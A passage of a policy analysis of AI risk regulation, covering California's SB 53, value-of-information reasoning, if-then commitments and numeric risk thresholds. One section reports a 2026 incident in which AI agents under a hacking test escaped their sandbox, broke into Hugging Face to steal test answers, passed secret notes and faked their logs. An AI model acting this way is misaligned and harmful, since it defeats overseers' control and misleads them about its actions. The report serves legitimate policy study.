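The votes on SB 53 fit the first prediction. California's Senate passed an early version 37 to 0. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, Senator Scott Wiener then added the transparency duties in July 2025. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists the final votes as 29 to 8 in the Senate and 59 to 7 in the Assembly. International agreement narrowed in the same way at Bletchley Park, where China signed the Declaration but wasn't among the ten countries in the session on testing models.

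The amendments fit the second prediction. The committee's staff wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Besides cutting the audits and penalties, the legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, took away the attorney general's power to change which developers the bill covered, and made the assessments of internal use confidential.

The bill still had opponents, even though it mostly requires companies to publish what they do. The Business Software Alliance (2025), which represents software companies, wrote to legislators on 21 August to oppose it. The staff still listed the Alliance as an opponent in September, along with Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association and others, but cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes.

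But they don't seem to have been the sceptics in the worked example. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies complained that the bill neglected the "very real risks posed by small but malicious models", and someone who thought catastrophe too improbable to regulate would be unlikely to argue that. Their other complaints were about trade secrets, deadlines and penalties. A company pays the full cost of its own compliance but would bear only part of the harm from a disaster, so it can reasonably object to a rule even if the rule would be good for society at every probability in the range.

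The amendments are further evidence of this. Even someone who put the probability at 0.2% should have accepted the early warnings that legislators cut, because they would have cost almost nothing. Legislators seem to have been bargaining with groups that could block or damage the bill, so the hypothesis holds better for interests than for probabilities.

A governor's veto can block a rule just as a dissenting camp can. Newsom blocked SB 1047 in California, and Hochul made New York's legislature give up its ban on unreasonably risky models. But Illinois enacted the independent audits that California had dropped, so California's political limits didn't apply to every state.

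## Acting in order to learn

California's legislators settled on disclosure largely through bargaining, but there is also a principled case for starting there. If experts disagree about how probable a catastrophe is, a government can pay to find out more first and leave the expensive choices until later. This reasoning would explain why British officials wrote in 2023 that AI risks, whatever their likelihood, "require further research". It would also explain why SB 53 requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but does not restrict what they release.

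### What it is worth to find out

The value of information is how much the expected result improves if one can learn something before choosing. In the earlier example, a catastrophe would cost $1,000 billion, sceptics put its probability at 0.2%, and a worried camp puts it at 10%. Suppose a minister thinks each camp is equally likely to be right. Binding standards have an expected loss of $11 billion on the sceptics' figure and $60 billion on the worried camp's, which averages $35.5 billion. The average is $46 billion for reporting, $51 billion for no rule and about $205 billion for a pause, so she should choose standards.

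Suppose she can find out which camp is right before she chooses. If the sceptics are right, she will pick reporting and expect to lose $1.9 billion. If the worried camp is right, she will pick standards and expect to lose $60 billion. The average is $30.95 billion, which is $4.55 billion less than she expects to lose if she chooses without finding out, so finding out is worth up to $4.55 billion. All of that gain comes from the case where the sceptics are right, because she then avoids wasting $9.1 billion on standards. She still won't know whether the catastrophe will happen, since even the worried camp thinks it probably won't.

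Someone who starts from different odds will get a different answer.

| Chance that the worried camp is right | Best choice without learning | Expected loss without learning | Expected loss after learning | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Reporting | $1.9 billion | $1.9 billion | $0 |
| 10% | Reporting | $10.7 billion | $7.7 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 23% | Reporting, narrowly | $22.2 billion | $15.3 billion | $6.9 billion |
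| 50% | Standards | $35.5 billion | $30.95 billion | $4.55 billion |
| 90% | Standards | $55.1 billion | $54.2 billion | $0.9 billion |

So this rule also needs a probability, because the minister has to say how likely each camp is to be right instead of how likely a catastrophe is. Giving even odds to 0.2% and 10% amounts to putting the chance of catastrophe at 5.1%, and anyone who rejects that figure will reject her $4.55 billion as well.

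People who disagree about the odds will agree on research much more often than on standards. In this example, a $100 million study that settled the question would be worth its cost to anyone who put the worried camp's chance of being right between about 0.3% and 99%. "Regardless of likelihood" is therefore only a slight exaggeration, as long as the research is cheap and conclusive.

Real research is seldom conclusive. At even odds, a study with an 80% chance of pointing to the right camp, whichever that is, would be worth about $0.6 billion, a seventh of what certainty would be worth. With a 75% chance, it would be worth nothing, because the minister would choose standards whatever the result. Information only has value, in this sense, if it could change what somebody does. A government that promises more research without knowing which finding would change its policy can't tell whether the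 research will be useful.

### Which mistakes can be undone

Research also takes time, and the danger continues while it is under way. Suppose the minister's study takes two years, and a fifth of all the danger and of each measure's cost falls in that period. If she relies on reporting alone until the results arrive, her expected loss is about $34 billion. Imposing standards at once, and dropping them if the sceptics prove right, reduces that to $31.9 billion. Both plans have a lower expected loss than never doing the study.

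Waiting becomes the better option if the money can't be recovered. If companies had to spend the whole $10 billion on the first day, dropping the standards later would save nothing, so acting early would leave the expected loss at $35.5 billion, compared with about $35 billion for waiting.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the general point in 1974, and Claude Henry did so independently in the same year. They were considering choices such as whether to build on wild land. Suppose a town could build a dam worth $10 million, but the dam would flood a valley that is equally likely to be worth nothing or $16 million. The valley is worth $8 million on average, so a simple comparison favours the dam. But if scientists will soon find out what the valley is worth, the town can wait and build only if it is worth nothing. That plan is worth $13 million on average. The extra $3 million is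 the option value of not having flooded the valley yet, and it would shrink if the delay were costly.

The value of keeping options open is often a reason for governments to regulate AI early, though it can look like a reason to hold off. A government that does nothing is allowing an activity that may be irreversible, like building a dam. Nobody can reverse an extinction, or recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Early restrictions keep options open, which can justify them even when the best estimate of the risk wouldn't justify making them permanent.

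Regulation has irreversible costs too, as the economist Robert Pindyck pointed out in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000). Companies can't recover money they have sunk into compliance, which favours waiting, while damage that can't be repaired favours acting early. Theory alone doesn't determine which effect is larger. With AI, the irreversible costs of restriction could include the deaths of patients waiting for a delayed cure.

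Scientists can study a valley without building a dam, but much of what people know about AI risk comes from building and testing powerful models. A complete pause would preserve options but slow learning. This is a reason to prefer measures that let developers continue in stages, with tests at each stage that could stop them.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, by Yoshua Bengio's team, gave the name "evidence dilemma" to the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting too long. The second report, in February 2026, kept the term and gave more weight to how quickly AI's abilities change and how slowly evidence about its effects arrives. The California Legislature's staff also recorded critics' view that the evidence was too limited to justify any regulation.

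In the worked example, acting too strictly would waste $9.1 billion and acting too weakly would cost $30.1 billion. This dilemma is much less serious for a cheap measure than for a costly one, so it makes little sense to give a single verdict on whether the evidence is "enough" for regulation.

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors, including the three leaders of California's working group, proposed easing the dilemma with policy that follows evidence and also helps produce it. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require large companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. These measures are much less burdensome than a mistaken ban, and most of them would be useful to a government whichever camp turned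 out to be right.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell also favored producing evidence, but they distrusted the slogan "evidence-based policy." In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), they warned that a high standard of proof can become a reason for delay. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries spent decades calling for more research. A 1969 memo at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson included the line "Doubt is our product."

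They also argued that the available evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers find it easier to measure familiar, countable harms than unprecedented ones. A strict evidence test would therefore systematically neglect some dangers, especially unprecedented ones such as catastrophe. They concluded that the first aim of regulation should be to find and study risks, so even a government that won't act without evidence should at least require some to be disclosed. They listed 15 goals for such regulation, including registration of models, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

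Their warning is hard to reconcile with a pure "learn first" rule, because a government following that rule can always find one more thing worth learning. The calculation above is a partial check, since research is worth waiting for only while its value exceeds the expected harm of the delay. But a company that profits from delay will dispute both numbers.

### Promising now to act later

An if-then commitment is meant to prevent indefinite waiting. As Holden Karnofsky described it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, its developer must have certain protections in place or delay the model. In one of his examples, the developer of a model that can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction would have to ensure that users couldn't easily get that help.

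Rules that take effect only when a model shows a dangerous ability can appeal to people who disagree about probabilities. Sceptics expect little burden from them, because they think the ability will never appear, or not for a long time. Worried people get a promise of action if it does. The two groups have to agree on what would count as dangerous, but not on how likely it is. In May 2024, at the summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to set such thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them.

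Such a promise works only if somebody checks for the condition, the condition appears before the harm, and the people who made the promise keep it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if they approached certain red lines.

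According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI announced in August that its coming model Astra had reached the company's own critical threshold for carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until security improved. OpenAI thus acted on a threshold set in advance, but it had written that threshold itself, and it also ran the tests and decided what the pause covered.

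A trigger set by the state would be harder for one company to weaken under pressure from a rival, but legislators would have to define it before anyone had seen the danger it was meant to detect.

### The fear of a first instalment

Opponents of regulation reasonably worry that reporting duties lead to heavier rules whatever the reports reveal. Supporters of the existing laws do little to ease that worry. The American Enterprise Institute defends the laws as a starting point. In *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call SB 53 "a critical first step" and write that it should not be the final chapter.

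In the worked example, the sceptics prefer reporting to no rule by only $0.1 billion. If they think reporting has a 1.1% chance of turning into binding standards regardless of the evidence, that advantage disappears, because standards would cost them $9.1 billion more. A sceptic can therefore reasonably oppose a nearly free reporting law without secretly agreeing with the worried camp.

Incident reports also give a one-sided picture, because they record failures but not periods without them. SB 53's transparency reports are more balanced, since large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk whether or not the results are alarming. Still, legislators never named a result that would lead them to repeal the law, or even to leave it unchanged. If heavier rules would come whatever the reports showed, the reports would have no value as information, and their cost should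 count as part of the cost of the heavier rules.

### What California learned, and from whom

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, long enough for a first test. Much of the information it produces stays inside the government. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services are confidential, and developers may set their own reasonable schedule for sending them. From 2027 the office must report each year to the Legislature and the governor on the incidents developers have told it about. The statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, bars the office from including anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

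The public can read only the companies' own documents, and even those are in dispute. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If that is right, OpenAI may have broken its own framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow.

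The most important information of the year came from a security incident. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes what happened. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the models to a computing environment without internet access. The agents found a previously unknown flaw, got online, and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

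KQED also reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions, and that Hugging Face detected and stopped it before OpenAI had linked the attack to its own test. According to Brandon Pho of Mission Local, an investigation by Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, later found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board where they left one another secret notes. About 700 agents had joined the attack, and agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their models, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

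By the state's reading, developers didn't have to report any of it to California. An official from the Office of Emergency Services testified at an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (California State Assembly, 2026) lists Anthropic and OpenAI as the hearing's opening speakers.

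Arnold and Llerena explain how an incident like this can fall outside SB 53. Because it caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, only the law's clause on deceptive models could apply, and that clause excludes behaviour that a test was designed to elicit. KQED took this exception to cover OpenAI's evaluation. On Arnold and Llerena's more careful reading, the exception arguably doesn't apply, because the test was meant to elicit hacking in a closed environment, not deception or an attack on a real company. They were still unsure whether the clause itself applied, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden anything. The faked logs have since strengthened the case that it does.

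They considered the clause's other condition, "materially increased catastrophic risk", the hardest to satisfy. A theft of test answers is far removed from 50 deaths. The more basic problem is that a company has to judge the risk before the duty to report applies, although they say the purpose of reporting is "to produce that information, not to require that it be known" beforehand.

They would have companies report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding: unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and security failures. This is very close to a value-of-information test. Since such reports cost little, they would accept broad reporting requirements, and they want regulators to be able to adjust them as some kinds of event become familiar. They also warn that if a company has to report the results of any risk assessment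 it performs but can decide how thorough to be, it has a reason to perform fewer or worse assessments.

The July 2025 draft would have provided some of this. It required developers to report any model that reached their own danger threshold, but legislators dropped that duty. Had they kept it, OpenAI would have had to report Astra to the state.

OpenAI's voluntary disclosure filled part of the gap, but the company set the terms. METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked. California Attorney General Rob Bonta has more power to compel answers. He subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026) and sued it in November, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the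 attack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

### Did the information change the measure?

It changed what officials asked for. Even OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, called in August for a stronger SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that none of the summer's breakouts had triggered SB 53. On 18 September Governor Newsom signed California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). He cited apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products, and agents that had defeated security measures and hacked other companies, "in some instances undetected for months".

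Newsom gave state agencies until 16 November to advise him on four changes:

- placing independent verifiers inside large developers' laboratories
- having outsiders check the documents that developers must file
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works
- a wider definition of the incidents that developers must report.

Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that the order revived parts of a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. The order gives no probability of catastrophe. It calls for advice on whether the measures are technically feasible and likely to be effective, which are the other inputs a break-even calculation would need, though state officials do not seem to have been doing one.

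The recommendations went further than the order. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a release of 18 November from the Governor of California, lists baseline standards written by the state instead of by the companies, and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Under the recommendations, the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement. The release refers to "dozens of recent incidents" and warns that the risk of catastrophic events "will mount" without stronger oversight, but it does not estimate how large the risk is.

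None of this binds developers yet. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. Newsom signed two bills on auditing in September, but neither requires developers to undergo an audit (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme for approved verifiers, and AB 1405 sets up a register of auditors from 2029. Legislators had introduced both bills before the summer's incidents.

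Officials who had trusted the sceptics could reasonably have wanted more after the summer, as the worked example shows. Suppose the worried camp's view of AI implied a 60% chance of an incident like the summer's by now, and the sceptics' view implied 20%. A minister who had given the worried camp a 10% chance of being right should raise that to 25%. Her probability of catastrophe then rises from 1.2% to 2.65%, just above the 2.5% at which standards become the best option. A minister who started at 5% would only get to about 14%, and should stay with reporting.

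The 60% and 20% are invented, and the result depends on them. Sceptics who always expected agents to cheat in tests, but doubt that cheating leads to catastrophe, would have thought the incident nearly as likely as the worried camp did, so they should hardly change their estimates of catastrophe. Scott Wiener told Mission Local that the critics who called his warnings science fiction had been proved wrong. He has a strong case on models escaping their developers' control, but the break-ins are much weaker evidence for his warnings about mass casualties.

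Singer and colleagues, reviewing SB 53 in November, treat the break-ins as a sign that formerly hypothetical risks are now documented. They want California to ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents. They defend the law's basic approach, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* called "trust but verify", under which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it. The review isn't fully independent, since one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the group that proposed the approach and now works at Anthropic. But that makes its admission that incident reporting needs work more telling.

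No state official had specified in advance what evidence would lead to heavier rules. Newsom's 2024 veto message named none, and SB 53 only provided for yearly advice on updating some definitions. So the sceptics can suspect that almost any bad news would have produced the November recommendations, and the worried camp can complain that the state began designing its response only after the attack. A bill passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, about eighteen months after the attack, unless two-thirds of legislators voted to make it urgent.

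An added clause in SB 53 could have prevented some of this, for instance by requiring outside audits once any developer's model had broken into a real company's systems. The sceptics would have known what they were agreeing to, and the worried camp would not have had to wait. But legislators did set one trigger in 2025, the definition of a critical safety incident, and under the state's interpretation it did not cover the first case that mattered.

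## Whether rules should state a number

SB 53's clause on deceptive models applies only if the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and specialists who studied the break-ins of summer 2026 weren't sure that it did. Legislators could have used a figure instead, for example by requiring developers to report anything that adds more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an incident with 50 deaths. Regulators of reactors, aircraft and factories have used figures like this for decades.

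A figure is easier to check than a word. If officials estimate that a model adds 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an epidemic, biologists can go through the estimate and point to the step they think is wrong, which they can't do if officials say only that the model "could" cause one. A figure also limits what officials can do. If the law lets them restrict a model only when the risk is above 1%, they will struggle to justify restricting one company's model at 0.01% while approving a rival's at 2%.

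A figure can also show when to drop a rule. California's legislators justified SB 53 by citing concern about AI, and such concern will probably always exist. If they had written that the yearly chance of a catastrophe was above 1 in 1,000, opponents could have sought repeal once the best estimates fell below that.

### Limits for reactors and factories

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, adopted the goal that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the lives and health of people nearby. It then defined "significant" with a number. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the chance of dying promptly in a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the chance of dying in all other accidents. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of accidental death each year, so the limit works out to 1 in 2 million a year.

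Nobody can observe a risk that small, so engineers mostly work with a related figure, the chance that a reactor's core overheats and suffers severe damage. They estimate it from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators, and aim for less than 1 in 10,000 a year for each reactor. These estimates can be checked, slowly, against operating history. Five commercial reactors have melted down, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about 1 per 4,000 reactor-years. Only one of the five was American, so the record doesn't show that American plants miss the goal, but an engineer who claims one in a million would have to explain why that figure is so far below the historical rate.

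The commission treats these figures as goals, and a plant that misses one doesn't have to close. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that American regulators use them to judge whether existing plants need new requirements. The figures therefore help regulators decide when a plant is safe enough.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets firmer limits. It published them for nuclear power in 1988 and extended them to industry generally in 2001. A risk above the upper limit is intolerable almost regardless of the benefits, and one below the lower limit is broadly acceptable. Employers must reduce a risk between the two until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a standard known as "as low as reasonably practicable".

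Suppose a machine gives each of 100 workers a 1 in 20,000 chance of being killed each year. Over 20 years that comes to 0.1 expected deaths. If the state values preventing a death at £2 million, a guard that removes the danger is worth £200,000. A guard that costs £300,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under the British rule the employer would probably have to buy it.

| Regulator | Harm | Yearly chance | Role of the figure |
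|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear | Prompt death of an average person living within a mile | 1 in 2 million | Goal |
| US nuclear | Severe core damage at one reactor | 1 in 10,000 | Supporting goal |
| UK safety | Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 | Intolerable above this |
| UK safety | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Intolerable above this |
| UK safety | Death of either | 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable below this |
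| UK safety | One accident at a major site that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 | Intolerable above this |

The last row is close to the size of harm in SB 53, so it allows a rough comparison with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert forecast implied roughly one major AI-driven event every 25 years, or about 4% a year, which is nearly 200 times the British limit. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the limit covers one site while the forecast covers all the AI in the world, and some of the events might kill nobody. But if ten developers shared the risk equally, each would still be at about 20 times the limit.

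Numbers don't determine how much risk people should accept. Koessler and her co-authors cite a survey of the limits that different regulators apply to accidents with 1,000 deaths. A British limit for transporting dangerous substances set the unacceptable level at a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000. A Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels set it at 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. Both regulators had far better data than anyone has on AI.

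### Benzene and leaded petrol

American courts have had to decide whether an agency must estimate a risk numerically before regulating it. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, OSHA, cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures. The agency assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe, so it set the limit as low as it thought industry could manage. It didn't estimate how many workers would fall ill at the old limit.

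The Supreme Court struck down the rule in 1980, in a case usually called the *Benzene* decision. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, held that the agency first had to find a "significant" risk. He wrote that a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour containing benzene significant. These risks differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left the agency to choose a point between them. He added that the requirement wasn't "a mathematical straitjacket" and that the agency could make cautious assumptions where the science was uncertain.

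OSHA has used 1 in 1,000 as its guide ever since. In 1987 it reissued the same benzene limit, this time estimating that among 1,000 workers exposed for 45 years, benzene would cause about 95 leukaemia deaths at the old limit and about 10 at the new one. The evidence for a strict rule had been strong, and the demand for a number made the agency set that evidence out. But workers breathed benzene under the old limit for another nine years. Justice Thurgood Marshall had warned in his dissent that the court was making workers bear the burden of scientific uncertainty.

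Four years before *Benzene*, a federal appeals court took a more permissive view of evidence in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). The Environmental Protection Agency had ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol, under a law that covered additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Scientists knew that lead was poisonous but disagreed about how much of the lead in people's blood came from cars. The manufacturers argued that the agency had to prove actual harm.

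The judges upheld the order by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that "endanger" covers a small chance of a great harm as well as a large chance of a smaller one, and that the agency could draw conclusions from trends, preliminary data and incomplete theories but could not act on "hunches or wild guesses". The agency turned out to be right. Between 1976 and 1980, as the use of leaded petrol fell by about half, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than a third.

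The two rulings can be reconciled because *Benzene* is about what an agency must find, while *Ethyl* is about what evidence can support a finding. An agency could satisfy both by using suggestive evidence to conclude that a risk is probably above 1 in 1,000. Evidence that AI agents can break into companies would easily pass Wright's test. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction might not, since he called any such figure "a wild guess". The EU court's *Pfizer* judgment, which bans reliance on "mere conjecture", leads to a similar result.

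### Risk thresholds for AI

Koessler and her co-authors compare the capability thresholds that AI companies already use with risk thresholds, which set how likely and severe a harm must be to count as unacceptable. In 2024 they found that companies seemed to focus mostly on whether a capability could cause great harm and to neglect how likely that was. A company that works this way may set its limits too strictly, because other obstacles may prevent the harm even when a model has the capability.

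Suppose a company sets a risk threshold under which no model may add more than 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of a successful biological attack. It believes that 20 groups a year would try, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without the model and 1 in 10,000 with it. The model would then raise the yearly chance of a successful attack from 0.02% to 0.2%, an increase of 0.18 points, or 18 times the limit. The company could release the model only with safeguards that deny its help to about 17 in every 18 groups. If only one group a year would try, the increase would be 0.009 points, and the company could release the model without safeguards.

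So the result depends heavily on the number of groups, and an AI company has little idea what that number is. Intelligence agencies know more about the groups but less about the models. Koessler and her co-authors list this split in knowledge among several reasons why estimates of AI risk are unreliable. They also warn that a company with a limit to meet has an incentive to produce low estimates. Regulators could respond by checking the estimates, requiring outside assessors, or asking different experts about different steps, so that no single assessor controls the final estimate.

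They recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. A company should first choose an acceptable level of risk, then work out which capabilities would push the risk above it, and rely mainly on tests for those capabilities. If the estimated risk is above the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, rather than stop automatically. They think companies could rely more on the numbers as the estimates improve.

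One of their best arguments is that a company should fix the limit before it sees the result, because once it has spent heavily on a model, it has a strong incentive to judge the risk acceptable. They think regulators have the best claim to set the limits, since the public bears most of the harm. Whoever sets them must also choose a time period, a list of harms to count and a baseline. If each company measures its model only against its competitors' models, all the models can become steadily more dangerous while each stays within its limit.

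### What the EU Code requires

The European Union has gone further than California in requiring developers to consider likelihood. Its AI Act requires risk measures for the most capable general-purpose models to take account of the "severity and probability" of the risks. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

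The safety chapter covers four kinds of danger: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each, a signatory must model how the harm could come about and estimate its probability and severity. It must also set acceptance criteria in advance, explain why they are appropriate, and leave a margin for error. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

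But signatories don't have to use numbers. The Code allows estimates as percentage ranges or sums of money, but it also allows words, such as a table that rates the probability "unlikely" and the impact "high". "Unlikely" means 25% to 35% on the British probability yardstick, but plenty of people would use it for 1%. The acceptance criteria rest mainly on tiers of capability, and companies may add risk estimates. Unlike SB 53, the Code requires developers to think about likelihood and write down a conclusion, but each developer still chooses its own scale and decides how much risk is too much.

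### Attempts to produce the numbers

SaferAI, a non-profit organisation in France, has tried to show that companies and regulators could do better than describing risks in words, by estimating them in numbers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states. For each, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attempt.

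Because the factors are multiplied, modest changes compound. If 1,000 groups each make ten attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed and each success does $100,000 of damage, the yearly loss is $20 million. If AI adds 200 groups and raises the success rate to 3%, the loss becomes $36 million.

The researchers took the figures without AI from case studies and data on past attacks, then asked how the figures would change if AI could solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty. Nine security experts answered for one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For the other eight, the team used language models instructed to act as experts, and a human specialist checked the results for implausible values. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. In the other two, the language models predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers.

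In the scenario that both groups assessed, the language models' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But the models' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was in places more than ten times higher. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet. That seems right, but the exercise showed that the disagreement is mostly about how many people would attack and how much damage they would do, and police forces and insurers can help estimate both. The team's companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), is meant to extend the approach to all four dangers in the EU Code, though cyberattack risk is probably the easiest to estimate because there are so many attacks to count.

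A harder problem is that the worst disaster may be one that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. An analyst who relies only on past disasters gives the second and third groups a probability of zero. The paper proposes that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios while a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how likely and how costly each one is. The teams would repeat this, and each round would move some disasters from the unimagined group to the imagined one.

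They adapt a standard insurance model in which disasters arrive at random and each does a random amount of damage. They argue that underwriters should be independent of the writers, partly to keep a vivid story from seeming more probable than it is.

*Dark Speculation* models the exercise on American terrorism insurance. The government has asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The insurers didn't have to estimate the chance that anyone would set off such a bomb, and for AI the chance of a catastrophe is harder to estimate than the damage. The paper supports its proposal with a mathematical model but doesn't estimate AI risk.

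### The case against using the forecasts

Some critics think governments should ignore numbers for the worst outcomes altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, start from the liberal principle that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts AI because of a probability must therefore be able to justify that probability. They consider the ways a forecaster might do so and reject each one.

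An insurer can estimate a driver's risk by counting accidents among similar drivers. Forecasters have looked for cases similar to human extinction caused by AI, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but these provide little evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids larger than any ever observed because they know how the frequency of impacts falls with size. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it.

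**Trusting the forecaster's judgment.** Without past cases or a theory to base it on, a probability is a guess, and the guesses differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it very close to zero.

A good track record in forecasting elections may not show that someone can forecast extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also show that ordinary scoring can hardly detect forecasters who exaggerate small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, their forecasts differ on only one event in 100, and then only slightly. Under a common logarithmic scoring rule, the more accurate forecaster leads by an average of around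 0.0001 per forecast. Luck moves each score by about 0.3, so it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be confident who was better.

They suspect that the forecasts tend to be too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. The logarithmic scoring rule also penalizes anyone who gives too low a probability to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to guess high.

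Their case about extinction is strong, but their argument about scoring proves less than it seems to, because it concerns people who say 1% when the truth is far lower. By the same formula, about 10,000 forecasts would be enough to detect a forecaster who never goes below 10%, and many of the most alarming estimates are at least that high. One would still have to assume that skill at other questions carries over to forecasting extinction.

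The argument is also much weaker for smaller disasters. Billion-dollar cyberattacks and industrial accidents with more than 50 deaths have happened, so forecasters of the harms in SB 53 have some cases to count. But past cases can mislead. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that a trend line through the deaths AI has caused so far would describe current systems, when people are worried about future ones.

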